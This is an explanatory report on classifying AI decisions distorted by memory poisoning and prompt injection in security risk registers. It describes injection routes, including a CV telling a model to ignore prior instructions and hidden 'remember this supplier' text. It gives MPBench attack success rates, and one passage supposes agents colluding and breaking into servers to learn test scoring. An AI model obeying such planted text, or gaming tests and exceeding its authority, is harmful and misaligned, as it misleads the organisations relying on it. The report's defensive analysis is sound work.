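# Classifying distorted AI decisions from memory poisoning and agent compromise in security risk registers

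## AI memory, agents and risk registers: the background

A security risk register lists what could go wrong with an organisation's information systems. For each risk, it records a judgement of how likely it is and how much damage it would do, along with how the organisation plans to respond. The familiar entries concern stolen data and interrupted service. AI systems with memory introduce a different harm, in which an outsider changes what the system has stored or what it reads, the system makes a wrong recommendation, and somebody acts on it. This can happen without any data theft or outage, so a register built around breaches and outages has no obvious place for it. "Decision-integrity harm" is a working term for this, not an established category.

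### How an agent remembers

Most of today's AI assistants run on large language models (LLMs), which take in text and produce more text. An agent is a system that uses such a model to carry out a task over several steps. The AI company Anthropic defines agents as "models using tools in a loop", according to *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, an October 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan in Schneier on Security. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a web search, a mailbox or an ordering system. The model processes the request, calls a tool, uses the result to choose the next step, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished.

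A model on its own carries nothing over from one session to the next. Agent memory is information that an agent keeps from one session and reads back in later ones. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a coding assistant without memory that relearns the layout of the same files every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. The survey also cites the MemoryArena benchmark, in which agents with an active memory completed over 80% of linked tasks spread across several sessions, compared with roughly 45% for a version that had only a long prompt to work from. A firm that switches off its agents' memory because of security concerns therefore gives up some of their ability to complete work that spans several sessions.

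Du writes the whole cycle as two equations, here slightly simplified:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step *t* the agent receives an input *x*, such as a user's message or the text returned by a tool, and takes an action *a*. The function π represents how the model chooses that action from the input, the agent's current goals *g*, and *R(M, x)*, the part of the memory *M* that a search retrieves for that input. In the second line, *U* then updates the memory using the input, the action, the feedback *o* from the outside world and any reward signal *r*. A well-designed system adds new entries and also summarises, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes entries.

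The first equation implies a security problem, because someone who can alter *M* can alter *a* without touching the model, the user's request or the goals.

The search step matters as much as the memory store because a false note has no effect until a search retrieves it. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), another survey, distinguishes the whole repository from the portion that the agent retrieves for one decision. According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), the system then formats the retrieved material for the model to read directly, for example as snippets of text. The false note appears in the prompt as a few more lines near the user's question, but the model may still not act on it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that remembers a user's pollen allergy but overlooks it when planning a spring outing.

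Some products use fixed rules to decide what to keep in memory, such as summarising after a set number of turns or deleting records after a set number of days. Others give the model a "save this" tool and let it choose, so any text that influences the model can end up in memory.

### Four kinds of storage

Saved facts about the user are the simplest kind of AI memory. Microsoft (2026) says assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot can remember preferred formats, key contacts, recurring tasks and details of past projects. Copilot shows saved memories in its settings, where users can read them individually and delete any that look wrong.

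Conversation summaries are harder to inspect. When a conversation outgrows what the model can take in at once, the software condenses the older part, and later condenses the result again, losing details along the way. Du gives the example of an agent that handles 50 user interactions a day. After a week, its history has been condensed at least three times, and a rare detail such as the day-one instruction "never call the production database directly" tends to be lost by the third. Planted text can survive the same process that drops a safeguard, since, according to the essay on Schneier on Security, a summary of a conversation that contains an injected instruction includes the injection.

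The system may also search a document store when it answers, a method usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software finds the passages closest to the question and pastes them into the prompt. Researchers disagree about whether this is memory. *Learning to Remember* (2026) leaves out methods that only perform one-off retrieval, while Torra and Bras-Amorós (2026), in *Memory poisoning and secure multi-agent systems*, treat RAG as a form of semantic memory, meaning memory for general facts as opposed to past events. The distinction hardly matters for a single decision, because a false document misleads the model about as well as a false memory does. It matters more for the clean-up, because the policy library an agent searches may belong to a different department from the agent.

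Instruction files state the agent's purpose, the rules it must follow and the tools it may use. The software typically loads them at the start of every session, without a search. A change to an instruction file therefore has the broadest effect of the four, because it is present for every question, while a false saved fact about one supplier affects only the questions that retrieve it.

### Why a model follows instructions it finds

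An attacker does not need a login to any of these stores if the agent reads material from outside. In a prompt injection, the attacker writes text that makes the model set aside its intended instructions and do something else. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre distinguishes direct injection, typed into the chat box, from indirect injection, hidden in web pages, documents, emails or support tickets that the model will later read. Indirect injection matters most for an agent with a browser and a mailbox.

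In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score each CV against the job requirements. One candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model follows this text as an instruction, although the CV was supposed to be data.

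Older software had a problem that looks similar. SQL is the language in which programs give commands to databases, and for years attackers could type SQL commands into a web form and have the database run them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database never runs the input as a command. David C argues that language models offer no way to enforce this separation. The developer's instructions and the candidate's CV reach the model as one run of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, or mark the outside text as data, but the underlying technology still has no built-in distinction between the two. Schneier and Raghavan make the same point from the attacker's side, noting that if the developer marks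 off the data with a delimiter, the attacker can include that delimiter in the data.

Both are arguments about how the models work, and neither includes an estimate of how often attacks succeed. David C accepts that marking outside text makes injection harder, but doubts that anyone will ever prevent it completely. He concludes that risk owners should treat prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after the organisation has applied its defences, and should use ordinary, non-AI means to limit what the system can do.

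### What persistence adds

Without memory, planted text can affect an agent only while it is in the model's context, so the attack has to succeed within that one exchange. Memory poisoning means getting false facts or unauthorised instructions stored in an agent's memory so that they affect later sessions. The attacker then doesn't have to be present when the agent makes its decision.

A June 2026 Microsoft post on protecting AI memory describes a hypothetical attack. A user opens a shared document with instructions hidden in its formatting. The assistant processes the document and nothing happens. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions. The assistant writes the attacker's content into its memory, and from then on the attacker receives updates to the user's schedule. By that point the user has little reason to suspect the document, and the attack is harder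 to investigate because its cause and effect occur in different sessions. According to the post, memory events usually happen in the background, outside the user's conversation, so a person who approves the agent's visible actions may never see it write to memory.

Du's equations also suggest that a bad memory entry can lead an agent to a bad decision, which the agent then records as experience. One bad write, in Du's words, "can pollute the store for many steps downstream".

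Microsoft's shared-document case ends in a data leak, which a conventional risk register can handle. Its earlier post describes a case that ends in a purchasing decision instead. A chief financial officer clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog, and a hidden instruction behind the button makes the assistant remember a certain cloud provider as the best for enterprise investments. Weeks later, the officer asks for a comparison of providers and gets a confident recommendation, and the company commits millions to a multi-year contract. Both cases are invented, but Microsoft reports finding over 50 real prompts of this kind from 31 companies.

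### What a risk register is for

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the standard American account of risk registers. The people who run individual systems know what could go wrong with them. Senior managers decide how much to spend on these risks, and have to weigh them against financial, legal and other risks. The register gives senior managers the information from the people who run the systems, in a form that allows comparison.

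Each row in a risk register starts as a scenario. It has to name the threat, the weakness it exploits, the thing it damages and the result, because a general statement like "I'm worried about floods" can't be analysed. In one of the document's examples, construction work severs a fibre-optic cable that had no protective conduit, and the company loses access to its financial systems. The analyst estimates the scenario's likelihood and impact, then multiplies the two to get the exposure, which determines the row's priority. Finally, the organisation chooses a response. It can accept the risk, transfer part of it (usually to an insurer), mitigate it with security measures, or avoid it by giving up the activity.

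The document includes a sample register with made-up figures. Four of its five rows describe threats; the fifth is an opportunity to save money.

| Scenario | Likelihood | Impact | Exposure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware makes financial systems unavailable | 0.9 | 0.9 | 80% (high) | Mitigate, $3.7 million |
| Someone loses a portable computer with digital designs on it | 0.8 | 0.7 | 56% (moderate) | Mitigate, $275,000 |
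| A natural disaster cuts communications | 0.4 | 0.3 | 12% (low) | Transfer to an insurer, $125,000 |
| A thief takes a PC from reception | 0.75 | 0.1 | 7.5% (low) | Accept, no cost |

Security staff classify harmful results as losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the information. Integrity means that information and systems stay accurate and free of unauthorised changes, though standards word this differently. Availability means that people can use the information and systems when they need them. At Boston University, for example, an assessor looks for risks that may lead to any of these losses, then agrees an impact and a likelihood with the risk's owner before entering the risk in the university's register.

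Every threat in the NIST sample is a theft, a loss or an outage. Even the ransomware row, which has the category "System and Information Integrity", describes the damage as financial systems becoming unavailable. The gap is more in the examples than in the method. Elsewhere in the document, Quinn and colleagues discuss a software supplier's employees tampering with financial data, and they define impact broadly enough to include any consequence for the organisation's objectives. The gap in the examples still matters because people who fill in registers tend to start from them.

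### A purchasing assistant

A hypothetical firm uses an AI agent with persistent memory as its purchasing assistant. The assistant reads suppliers' web pages, compares offers and makes 1,200 supplier recommendations a year, on contracts averaging 40,000 euros. One supplier's page contains an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for AI systems to remember that supplier as the trusted choice. The assistant saves a note to that effect.

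Some weeks later, a buyer asks the assistant for a recommendation in a category that the supplier serves. The software retrieves the note from memory and places it in the prompt beside the genuine offers, and the assistant ranks the supplier first. The buyer, who has never seen the note, signs with the supplier. The same thing can happen with later requests. No customer record, price list or password has left the firm, and the assistant has worked without interruption.

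If the firm scores impact by the number of records exposed, the planted note has an impact of zero. Exposure is likelihood times impact, so even an analyst who thinks the attack almost certain, and enters a likelihood of 0.9, gets 0.9 × 0 = 0. The note then ranks below the PC stolen from reception. It may not appear in the register at all, since Quinn and colleagues allow an organisation to leave out risks below a minimum exposure that it sets. But a count of records does not measure the financial loss. Contracts worth 48 million euros a year (1,200 × 40,000) pass through the assistant, and the loss is some part of that sum, since the supplier sells only some of what the firm buys and would have won some of the contracts honestly.

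Few real organisations score risk by the number of records alone. The University of Wisconsin–Madison includes both the volume of data records and business criticality among the factors in its assessments. Cal Poly's *Information Security Asset Risk Level Examples* is closer to what the purchasing firm needs. It rates integrity separately from confidentiality, and one of its tests for a high-risk system is whether a breach of data integrity would significantly affect critical business processes. An analyst could use that scale to rate the planted note, provided that one false sentence in an assistant's memory counts as a breach of data integrity.

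## Deciding whether a case is a decision-integrity harm

Whether one false sentence in an assistant's memory counts as a breach of data integrity depends on how the analyst defines integrity. Some definitions require that nobody changes data without permission, while others require that a system does what its owners intended. Under most definitions of the first kind, the purchasing assistant's planted note is not a breach, even though the assistant is plainly not doing what the firm wanted.

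### Definitions of integrity

American law treats integrity as one part of information security. The U.S. Code (2011) defines it as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". The definition includes nonrepudiation, which means people can't credibly deny what they sent or did, and authenticity, which means information comes from its apparent source. The same wording appears in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199), which US federal agencies use to rate how much damage a breach could do.

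The word "improper" is open to interpretation. The assistant has permission to write to its own memory and used its own tool to do so, which suggests that nothing improper happened. But the supplier had no permission to add an entry to the firm's records, and adding an entry modifies the memory store. The note's authenticity also looks weak, since it sits among the assistant's memories as if the firm's staff had put it there. An analyst could defend either reading, though treating the change as improper seems closer to the purpose of the law.

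Some other official definitions are narrower. The entry for *integrity* in NIST's online glossary lists more than 20 definitions from the agency's publications, many of them nearly identical. Several require only that nobody has altered the data without authority since it was created, transmitted or stored. An older one, from the US Department of Defense, requires computerised data to match the source documents. The planted note meets that requirement too, because it matches the supplier's web page. A much broader definition, for navigation and timing services, treats integrity as a measure of how far users can trust the information to be correct, and includes warning them in time when they shouldn't use it.

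The narrow definitions are popular partly because software can test for them. When a program stores a file, it can compute a checksum, a short value derived from the file's contents. It computes the value again when it reads the file back, and if anyone has changed a character in between, the two values will almost certainly differ. Suppose the firm protects its assistant's memory in this way:

1. The assistant reads the supplier's page and saves a note that this supplier is the trusted choice.
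2. The software computes a checksum for the note.
3. Weeks later, a buyer asks for a recommendation, and the software retrieves the note and computes the checksum again.
4. The two values match, because nobody has touched the note since the assistant saved it.
5. The assistant reads the note and ranks the wrong supplier first.

A digital signature wouldn't help, because the assistant is an authorised writer and would have signed the note itself. The access log would show a permitted program making a permitted change. All of these measures protect the note only once it is stored, and it was already false by then. In their essay on Schneier on Security, Raghavan and Schneier call for "semantic integrity" to fill this gap, meaning checks on how a system interprets its data as well as on the data itself. They don't claim to know how to build such checks.

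*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, starts from the attacker's aim. For generative AI, it defines an integrity violation as an attack that interferes with a system so that it performs badly against its intended objectives and produces output that suits the attacker. Its parallel definition for predictive systems, such as image classifiers, specifies "deliberate interference". The planted note easily fits the generative AI definition, because the firm wants the best offer but the assistant's output now serves the supplier's aim of winning the contract. The note fits even though the stored text is intact.

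Vassilev and colleagues also point out that attackers can exploit businesses' trust in these systems. But their definition describes an attack, which may not cause any loss. If the buyer discards the poisoned recommendation, the firm has suffered no decision-integrity harm, even though the supplier attempted an integrity violation.

A broader scheme comes from Schneier and Ottenheimer (2025), in *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*. They divide integrity into four areas:

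- Input integrity concerns the quality and authenticity of what enters a system. They trace Facebook's 2021 outage to a single mistaken command.
- Processing integrity means that the system turns inputs into outputs correctly. In 2003, a control-room process failed to refresh properly, and the resulting blackout in the US and Canada affected 55 million people.
- Storage integrity concerns information as the system keeps and transmits it. A corrupted database file stopped all departing US flights in 2023.
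- Contextual integrity means that information flows in ways that people would expect. A smart speaker that builds advertising profiles from family conversations violates it, even if every word it records is accurate.

Schneier and Ottenheimer classify prompt injection as a failure of input integrity. This fits the purchasing case, where the fault began when the assistant treated the supplier's text as an instruction, before it stored anything.

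### What Biba's model says about the planted note

The idea that integrity is about behaviour is much older than language models. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) treats a system as having integrity if people can trust it to keep to a defined code of behaviour, whether or not the code is a good one. It lists false data as one way a system can improperly change what another does.

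Biba also separates direct threats, which he compares to an assault with a knife, from indirect ones, which he compares to poison hidden in food. He argues that to stop indirect threats, a system must know the ultimate source of a piece of information and the path it took whenever a program uses it. Security staff now call a record of that source and path "provenance".

His model gives every program and every data store an integrity level. Under one version, the low-water-mark policy, a program's level falls to match the least trustworthy thing it has read:

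$$il'(s) = \min(il(s),\; il(o))$$

Here *s* is the program, *o* is what it reads, *il* is the integrity level before the reading and *il′* is the program's level afterwards. A second rule says that a program may modify something only if that thing's level is no higher than the program's own:

$$s \text{ may modify } o \text{ only if } il(o) \le il(s)$$

Suppose the purchasing assistant and its memory both start at "high", and the supplier's page is "low". When the assistant reads the page, its own level drops to min(high, low), which is low. It then tries to save the note to its memory, which is still high. The system refuses because a program can write only to stores at or below its own level. Biba proves that, under these rules, information passed through any number of programs and stores never reaches a level above the one where it began. The supplier therefore gains nothing if the assistant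 summarises the page and has a second agent save the summary.

This clearly counts against the planted note, but the policy is very restrictive. A program's integrity level can only fall, and Biba admits that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", since the program must restart to recover its level. An assistant that had read one supplier's page could not then save the buyer's own preferences. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* sums up Biba's approach as "No write up, no read down", and a strict ban on reading down would stop a high-level assistant from reading suppliers' pages at all. Raghavan and Schneier argue that agents have to read untrusted sources to be useful.

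Another version in Biba's MITRE report may suit agent memory better. The system allows the write but lowers the integrity level of whatever the program changed. Biba thought this a poor fit for computer systems, because everything would tend to sink to the lowest level, and because it reveals improper changes without preventing them. Revealing them may be enough for an agent's memory. If every note has its own level, the software could store the supplier's claim at a low level and leave it out when the assistant ranks offers. Anything the assistant saved later in the same session would also get the low level, so the firm would still need to restart the assistant often.

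### What Clark and Wilson's model says about it

*Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) describes a model that David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney designed for businesses. Clark and Wilson had argued in 1987 that work on data security favoured confidentiality, which mattered most to the military, and neglected the integrity that companies needed. Their model divides data into trusted and untrusted, and allows users to change trusted data only through approved programs.

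Two of their rules apply to agent memory. An approved program must validate untrusted input or reject it, and trusted data must agree with the real world. In the purchasing case, the assistant's save tool is the approved program and the supplier's sentence is the untrusted input. Copying the sentence into memory without checking it breaks the validation rule. If the supplier has done nothing to earn the firm's trust, the note also breaks the real-world rule, even if its checksum matches.

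Validation is the difficult part, because a format check can reject a negative quantity or a nonexistent date on an order form but can't establish that a supplier deserves trust. The save tool would have to compare the claim with something the firm already knows, such as a list of approved suppliers, or ask a member of staff. This becomes more tiresome as the assistant saves more notes.

Clark and Wilson also call for separation of duties, which the workshop report illustrates with purchasing. One person requests the goods, another issues the purchase order, a third receives the delivery and a fourth authorises payment. This makes fraud harder because several people would have to collude. It offers less protection against a poisoned recommendation, because all four can do their jobs honestly after the assistant has chosen the wrong supplier. Separation of duties would help only if someone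 who had not used the assistant also compared the offers.

### A test in three questions

No standard defines decision-integrity harm, so any test for it is a working one. The definitions and models above suggest three questions:

1. Authorisation: was the influence on the system unauthorised?
2. Difference: would the system have decided differently without it?
3. Reliance: did anyone rely on the decision?

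A past incident counts as a decision-integrity harm if the answer to all three questions is yes and a loss followed. Most entries in a risk register describe events that haven't happened yet. For those, the analyst asks whether all three answers could plausibly be yes at once.

The firm allowed its assistant to read the prices and product descriptions on suppliers' pages, but it never agreed to let suppliers tell the assistant what to remember. A common mistake in assessing authorisation is to look only at the channel, which misses this distinction. Microsoft's June 2026 post gives a usable standard: a system should write to memory only when the entry reflects legitimate user intent and fits the purpose of the service, and it should record where the entry came from. The supplier's note fails on user intent because no buyer asked for it. The analyst doesn't have to prove malice or identify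 who wrote the instruction.

The difference question is whether the note caused the recommendation. To answer it, the firm needs to run the same request in a series of pairs, with and without the note, and compare the recommendations. A single rerun proves little because language models can give different answers to the same request. If the supplier comes first either way, it would have won the contract without the note, so the firm has a memory to clean up but no loss from that decision.

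The comparison should remove all the suspect material together. If the attacker has planted two notes and either would be enough to change the ranking, removing only one leaves the ranking the same, so an analyst who tests them one at a time will wrongly clear both.

Reliance means that a person or another system treats the decision as sound and acts on it. The buyer who signs the contract relies on the recommendation, and so does a finance program that automatically pays for whatever the assistant orders. If the buyer notices something odd about the ranking and chooses another supplier, the firm has had a near miss. The loss must also result from the reliance, which separates a bad purchasing decision from a theft, where the damage occurs whether or not anyone believed the assistant.

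### Route, altered asset, property and consequence

Registers often merge four things that an analyst should record separately. The route is how the attacker's content reached the system. The altered asset is what the content changed, such as a saved memory or an instruction file. The property is the aspect of security that failed, which could be confidentiality, integrity or availability. The consequence is what the organisation or its customers lost.

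A manager cannot tell from an entry called "prompt injection" or "memory poisoning" what the organisation could lose, because the first names only the attack route and the second only what happened to an asset. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy in their taxonomy, because attackers can use it against any of the three. The ransomware row in NIST's sample register has a similar problem, since it describes an outage but is filed under integrity.

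Three of the cases described so far look like this once the four are separate:

| Case | Route | Altered asset | Property | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's planted note | Web page | Agent memory | Integrity | The firm signs with the wrong supplier |
| Microsoft's shared document | Document with hidden instructions | Agent memory | Integrity of the memory, then confidentiality of the schedule | The attacker can follow the user's schedule |
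| CV with hidden text | Job application | The prompt for one decision; nothing stored | Integrity | An unsuitable candidate gets an interview |

The supplier's note and the shared document involve the same altered asset, so the same team might clean up after both. The supplier's note and the CV have similar consequences, so an analyst might estimate their costs in a similar way, although the CV affects only one decision and the note could affect many. A register with a single "threat type" column can show only one of these similarities.

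### Hard cases

Microsoft's shared document example is the simplest of the difficult cases. The attacker changed what the assistant did without authorisation, but nobody was harmed by trusting a decision, because the harm was complete once the schedule reached the attacker. This case belongs in the register as a confidentiality risk, with agent memory as the altered asset. If the same planted entry also made the assistant recommend the wrong meetings or suppliers, the organisation would have a second risk from the same cause, and that one would be a decision-integrity harm.

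Ordinary model error can cost a firm just as much. Suppose the purchasing assistant misreads a delivery record and saves a note that a supplier is unusually reliable. The false note changes the ranking and the buyer relies on it, but there was no unauthorised influence. Vassilev and colleagues leave this kind of inaccuracy out of their taxonomy because it results from flaws in design or implementation and needs no adversary. Purdue's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides on Biba's model, gives a reason access rules can't catch it. Keeping a program from reading a secret stops it leaking that secret, but a program can introduce bad information without having read any, so an organisation has to place some trust in the program itself.

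An error and an attack may leave the same sentence in memory, so they can be very hard to tell apart afterwards. If the system kept no provenance, the analyst can't determine whether the write was authorised and should record the cause as unknown. If there was an attack, recording it as an error by default would leave the attacker's route open.

Legitimate personalisation also changes decisions on purpose, and Microsoft lists it as one of the two purposes of memory. A buyer might tell the assistant to prefer suppliers that accept payment after 30 days, and the assistant should then rank offers differently. The buyer had permission to set that preference, so the system is working properly. The wording of a memory may not be enough to classify it, because "Prefer this supplier" is legitimate if the buyer typed it and poisoned if it came from the supplier's page.

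A case is harder to classify when the buyer has a private interest in the supplier. The buyer has permission to set preferences, but probably not for personal gain. Whether the influence was authorised depends on the firm's purchasing rules. If the rules forbid it, the case meets the test even though no outsider was involved. It is also ordinary fraud, which most registers will already have an entry for.

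Promotion by a lawful business is the case most likely to cause disagreement. The 31 companies behind the memory prompts that Microsoft found are real businesses, and their aim may have been only marketing. Even if a promoter broke no law, its influence is authorised only if the organisation that runs the assistant, or a user acting within its rules, agreed to it. A person who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button has agreed to a summary, but not to a lasting preference for the company that put the button there.

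Ordinary advertising is not a decision-integrity harm. If a supplier's page claims that its service is the best on the market, the assistant can weigh the claim against other offers, as a human buyer would. The firm sent the assistant to read such claims. Some cases are less clear, such as a page that is accurate and visible to everyone but worded to appeal to language models. A reasonable rule is to count a case as a harm when the text goes beyond describing the product and directs the assistant to remember something or rank offers in a certain way. Some firms may want a stricter rule, which they should write down before they have to apply it.

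Finally, an agent can stray from its task without an outside attacker. Suppose an AI developer tests a group of agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents start exchanging messages through an unapproved channel, and some of them break into another company's servers to find out how the test is scored.

This case does not meet the reliance condition for a decision-integrity harm, because the break-in does its damage without anyone treating the agents' decision as sound. No outsider has planted an instruction, although one could argue that the messages are an unauthorised influence on each agent that reads them, and that some agents would not join in otherwise. For the developer, it is a case of agents exceeding their authority, and for the other company it is an intrusion. Both risks belong in a register, but a defence against planted memories would not address either.

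### Does this harm need its own category?

One answer is that "integrity" already covers distorted AI decisions. Biba's 1977 definition was about systems behaving as intended, and he named false data as a threat. When Vassilev and colleagues extended the usual security categories to generative AI in 2025, the only new attacker objective they added was misuse, meaning attempts to get around the limits a system's owner has placed on it. They treated manipulated output as a violation of integrity. An organisation that follows them can keep its existing categories, compare its entries with everyone else's, and use existing scales such as Cal Poly's.

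The drawback is that many people will read "integrity" in the narrow sense. Someone who works from the glossary definitions about unaltered data will choose checksums, signatures and backups. The planted note passes checksum and signature checks, and a backup will restore it, so the entry would list the wrong defences even though its category is right.

Schneier and both of his co-authors would rather broaden the term. A broader term would helpfully cover the whole path from what the system reads to what it does, and it would give security staff a reason to look at what data means as well as how it is stored. But a broad definition can also include very different problems. Schneier and Ottenheimer's list of integrity failures includes a bug that showed ChatGPT users other people's conversations, an image generator that kept drawing chief executives as white men, and the faulty CrowdStrike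 update that crashed 8.5 million computers. Most registers would call the first a confidentiality breach and the last an outage. If all three are integrity failures, a manager can learn very little from the label about which risk to deal with first or who should deal with it.

A separate category would make the harm much more visible by giving it its own row, its own owner and a measure of impact based on decisions instead of records. But no standard defines such a category, so two firms could use the same name for different things. The same planted note might also be recorded both as an integrity breach and as a decision-integrity harm, in which case the register's total would count the loss twice. Neither NIST's taxonomy nor Schneier's essays propose a separate category.

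Participants at the 1987 workshop had a similar argument over whether Clark and Wilson's model was a rival to the US military's criteria for secure computers. According to the summary in Katzke and Ruthberg, they came to see the two as broadly compatible, since the military criteria dealt mainly with the operating system and Clark and Wilson dealt mainly with the application running on it. Much of the present dispute may have a similar solution. A register that records property and consequence separately can keep "integrity" as the property, in the sense that Vassilev and colleagues give it, and list "wrong decision, relied on" as the consequence. That gives the harm most of the visibility of a separate category without adding a new security property. The case for a new category is stronger in a register that allows only one label per risk, because "integrity" then has to cover both the property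 and the consequence, and many readers will take it to mean that somebody altered a file.

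## Tracing how the distortion gets in

To record the route and the altered asset, an analyst has to follow the attacker's content through the system. The content starts in a source, such as a web page. The agent writes some of it to memory, where it stays until a search retrieves it. The model then uses it in a decision, and a person or program acts on the result. An attack can fail at any of these steps, and most logs and defences cover only one or two of them.

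### From source to action

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) divides this path into six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute, share, and forget or roll back. It notes that the best place to stop an attack may not be the phase where the attacker got in. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) uses three steps: write, retrieve and act. For a risk register, it helps to add the source at the start and to separate the decision from the action, because decision-integrity harm begins only when someone relies on the decision.

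| Step | Who can influence it | What the system trusts | Evidence that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Anyone who can publish a page, send an email or share a document that the agent reads | That the text is information and contains no commands | The page or email, if nobody has changed or deleted it; records of clicked links |
| Write | The attacker, through the text; the developer, through the rules on what to save | The model's judgement that something is worth keeping | A log of the write, with its session and source |
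| Storage | Anyone with access to the store; software that merges or summarises entries | That the entries are the agent's own knowledge | The entry, its date and any earlier versions |
| Retrieval | The user, by wording the request; the attacker, by wording the entry so that searches find it | That a close match is relevant and safe | A record of what the search returned |
| Decision | Everyone whose text is in the prompt | Retrieved entries, sometimes as much as the user's request | The full prompt and the answer |
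| Action | The person or program that relies on the answer | That the recommendation is sound | The order, the approval and the payment |

An analyst can fill in the same columns for a real system. If there is no evidence for a step, the organisation may never be able to show how an attack got past it.

Planted text becomes trusted without anyone checking it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) says that agents treat retrieved entries as trusted knowledge and that current systems have no robust way to track where an entry came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* proposes labelling each entry's origin when the agent saves it. The label depends on the channel the text came through, such as the user's prompt or an outside document, and never on what the text claims about itself. An email that claims to state the user's preference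 would still be labelled as outside material.

That scheme assumes the channel is genuine. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft studied put a company's words into the user's message box, so a label based on the channel would presumably be "user".

The agent can also distort content while saving it. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker plants a payment instruction in a new supplier's PDF, with a stated expiry date of 30 June. The agent reads the PDF in May and saves the payment details without the expiry date. On 13 July it uses them to pay an invoice, and the money goes to an obsolete account. An analyst would need both the PDF and the saved entry to notice the missing date.

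The agent's own account of what happened is weak evidence, so an investigator should check the stored entries directly. Chen and colleagues do this instead of accepting an agent's claim that it saved or deleted something.

### Four channels into memory

Dash and colleagues assume that the attacker is an outsider who can't see the agent's memory and doesn't know which model it uses. All the attacker can do is plant text in material that the agent will read. They identify four write channels, meaning paths by which content enters memory:

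- **Explicit instruction:** the text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent saves it as given.
- **Standing policy:** the developer has told the agent to save relevant information, and the model judges what qualifies.
- **Compaction:** the software summarises a conversation into memory when it ends or reaches a size limit.
- **Experience to procedure:** the agent completes a task and saves the steps as a reusable skill.

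An explicit instruction specifies what the agent stores. In the other channels, the model selects what to keep, so the attacker has to plant something that seems worth keeping. Saved skills are especially valuable targets because the agent follows them step by step, whereas a saved fact only informs its reasoning.

Dash and colleagues attribute the success of these attacks to nine structural vulnerabilities. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or identify a statement's source. Two are in the prompts, which often give vague rules about what to save and don't instruct the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources when it summarises.

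The remaining five are in the system's design:

- Nothing checks an entry before the system stores it.
- Text from every source shares the same context.
- An outsider can force a summary by supplying enough text to reach the size limit.
- Nothing checks a new skill before the agent saves it.
- An agent that refines its own skills treats any step that ran without an error as proven, so it may build on a poisoned step.

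A firm that buys its model from a supplier can't do much about the two weaknesses in the model, but it may be able to rewrite the prompts and add checks.

### What MPBench found

To test the attacks, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 cases. In each case, the agent carries out a task that exposes it to planted text, and a language model then judges whether the attacker's content is in the agent's memory. A related request in a new session tests whether the stored content changes what the agent does. The researchers tested two personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B.

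In the table below, "stored" is the injection success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's content entered memory. "Followed" is the share of stored entries that affected the later session. Dash and colleagues call the "stored" figure the "attack success rate", a term other studies use for changed behaviour.

| Attack class | What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: stored / followed | Hermes: stored / followed |
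|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An instruction to remember something | 18% / 44% | 43% / 86% |
| Conditional command | An instruction that takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as "yes" | 68% / 14% | 76% / 93% |
| Salience-driven compaction | A claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45% / 11% | 85% / 70% |
| Policy-conformant fact | A false statement that looks like useful knowledge | 8% / 6% | 65% / 42% |
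| False precedent | An invented record of a past success | 32% / 12% | 73% / 35% |
| Skill procedure | An extra step in a task that the agent will save as a skill | Not applicable | 58% / 62% |
| Average | | 34% / 17% | 67% / 65% |

Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes stores planted content only about twice as often as OpenClaw, so most of this eightfold gap arises after the content is stored. Hermes loads its saved memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. An analyst who looked only at what an agent saves would miss this difference.

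Hermes also has looser rules about what to save, and summarises after only 2,200 characters. Dash and colleagues conclude that freedom to write and retrieve memories helps an agent with long tasks but also makes it easier to poison.

These rates may not carry over to other systems, since the researchers tested only one model. In the email, Slack and web cases, they also gave the agent the planted text in a block labelled as untrusted, instead of having it fetch the text with a tool. They say the delivery method doesn't affect behaviour, but a warning label could plausibly make a model more cautious.

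The study also tested four defences against prompt injection. PromptArmor had the best balance, catching 68% of attacks and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless text. DataFilter caught only 23% and wrongly flagged 53%. All four did worse when the planted text contained no command. PromptArmor, for example, caught 84% of attacks with recognisable commands or triggers but only 43% of those without. Retraining or adapting three of the defences for memory poisoning made little difference overall.

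A false statement about a supplier can look exactly like a true one and contain no command for a command filter to detect. A register entry that lists such a filter as its only defence therefore leaves the risk of false facts largely unaddressed.

### Poisoning through email and calendars

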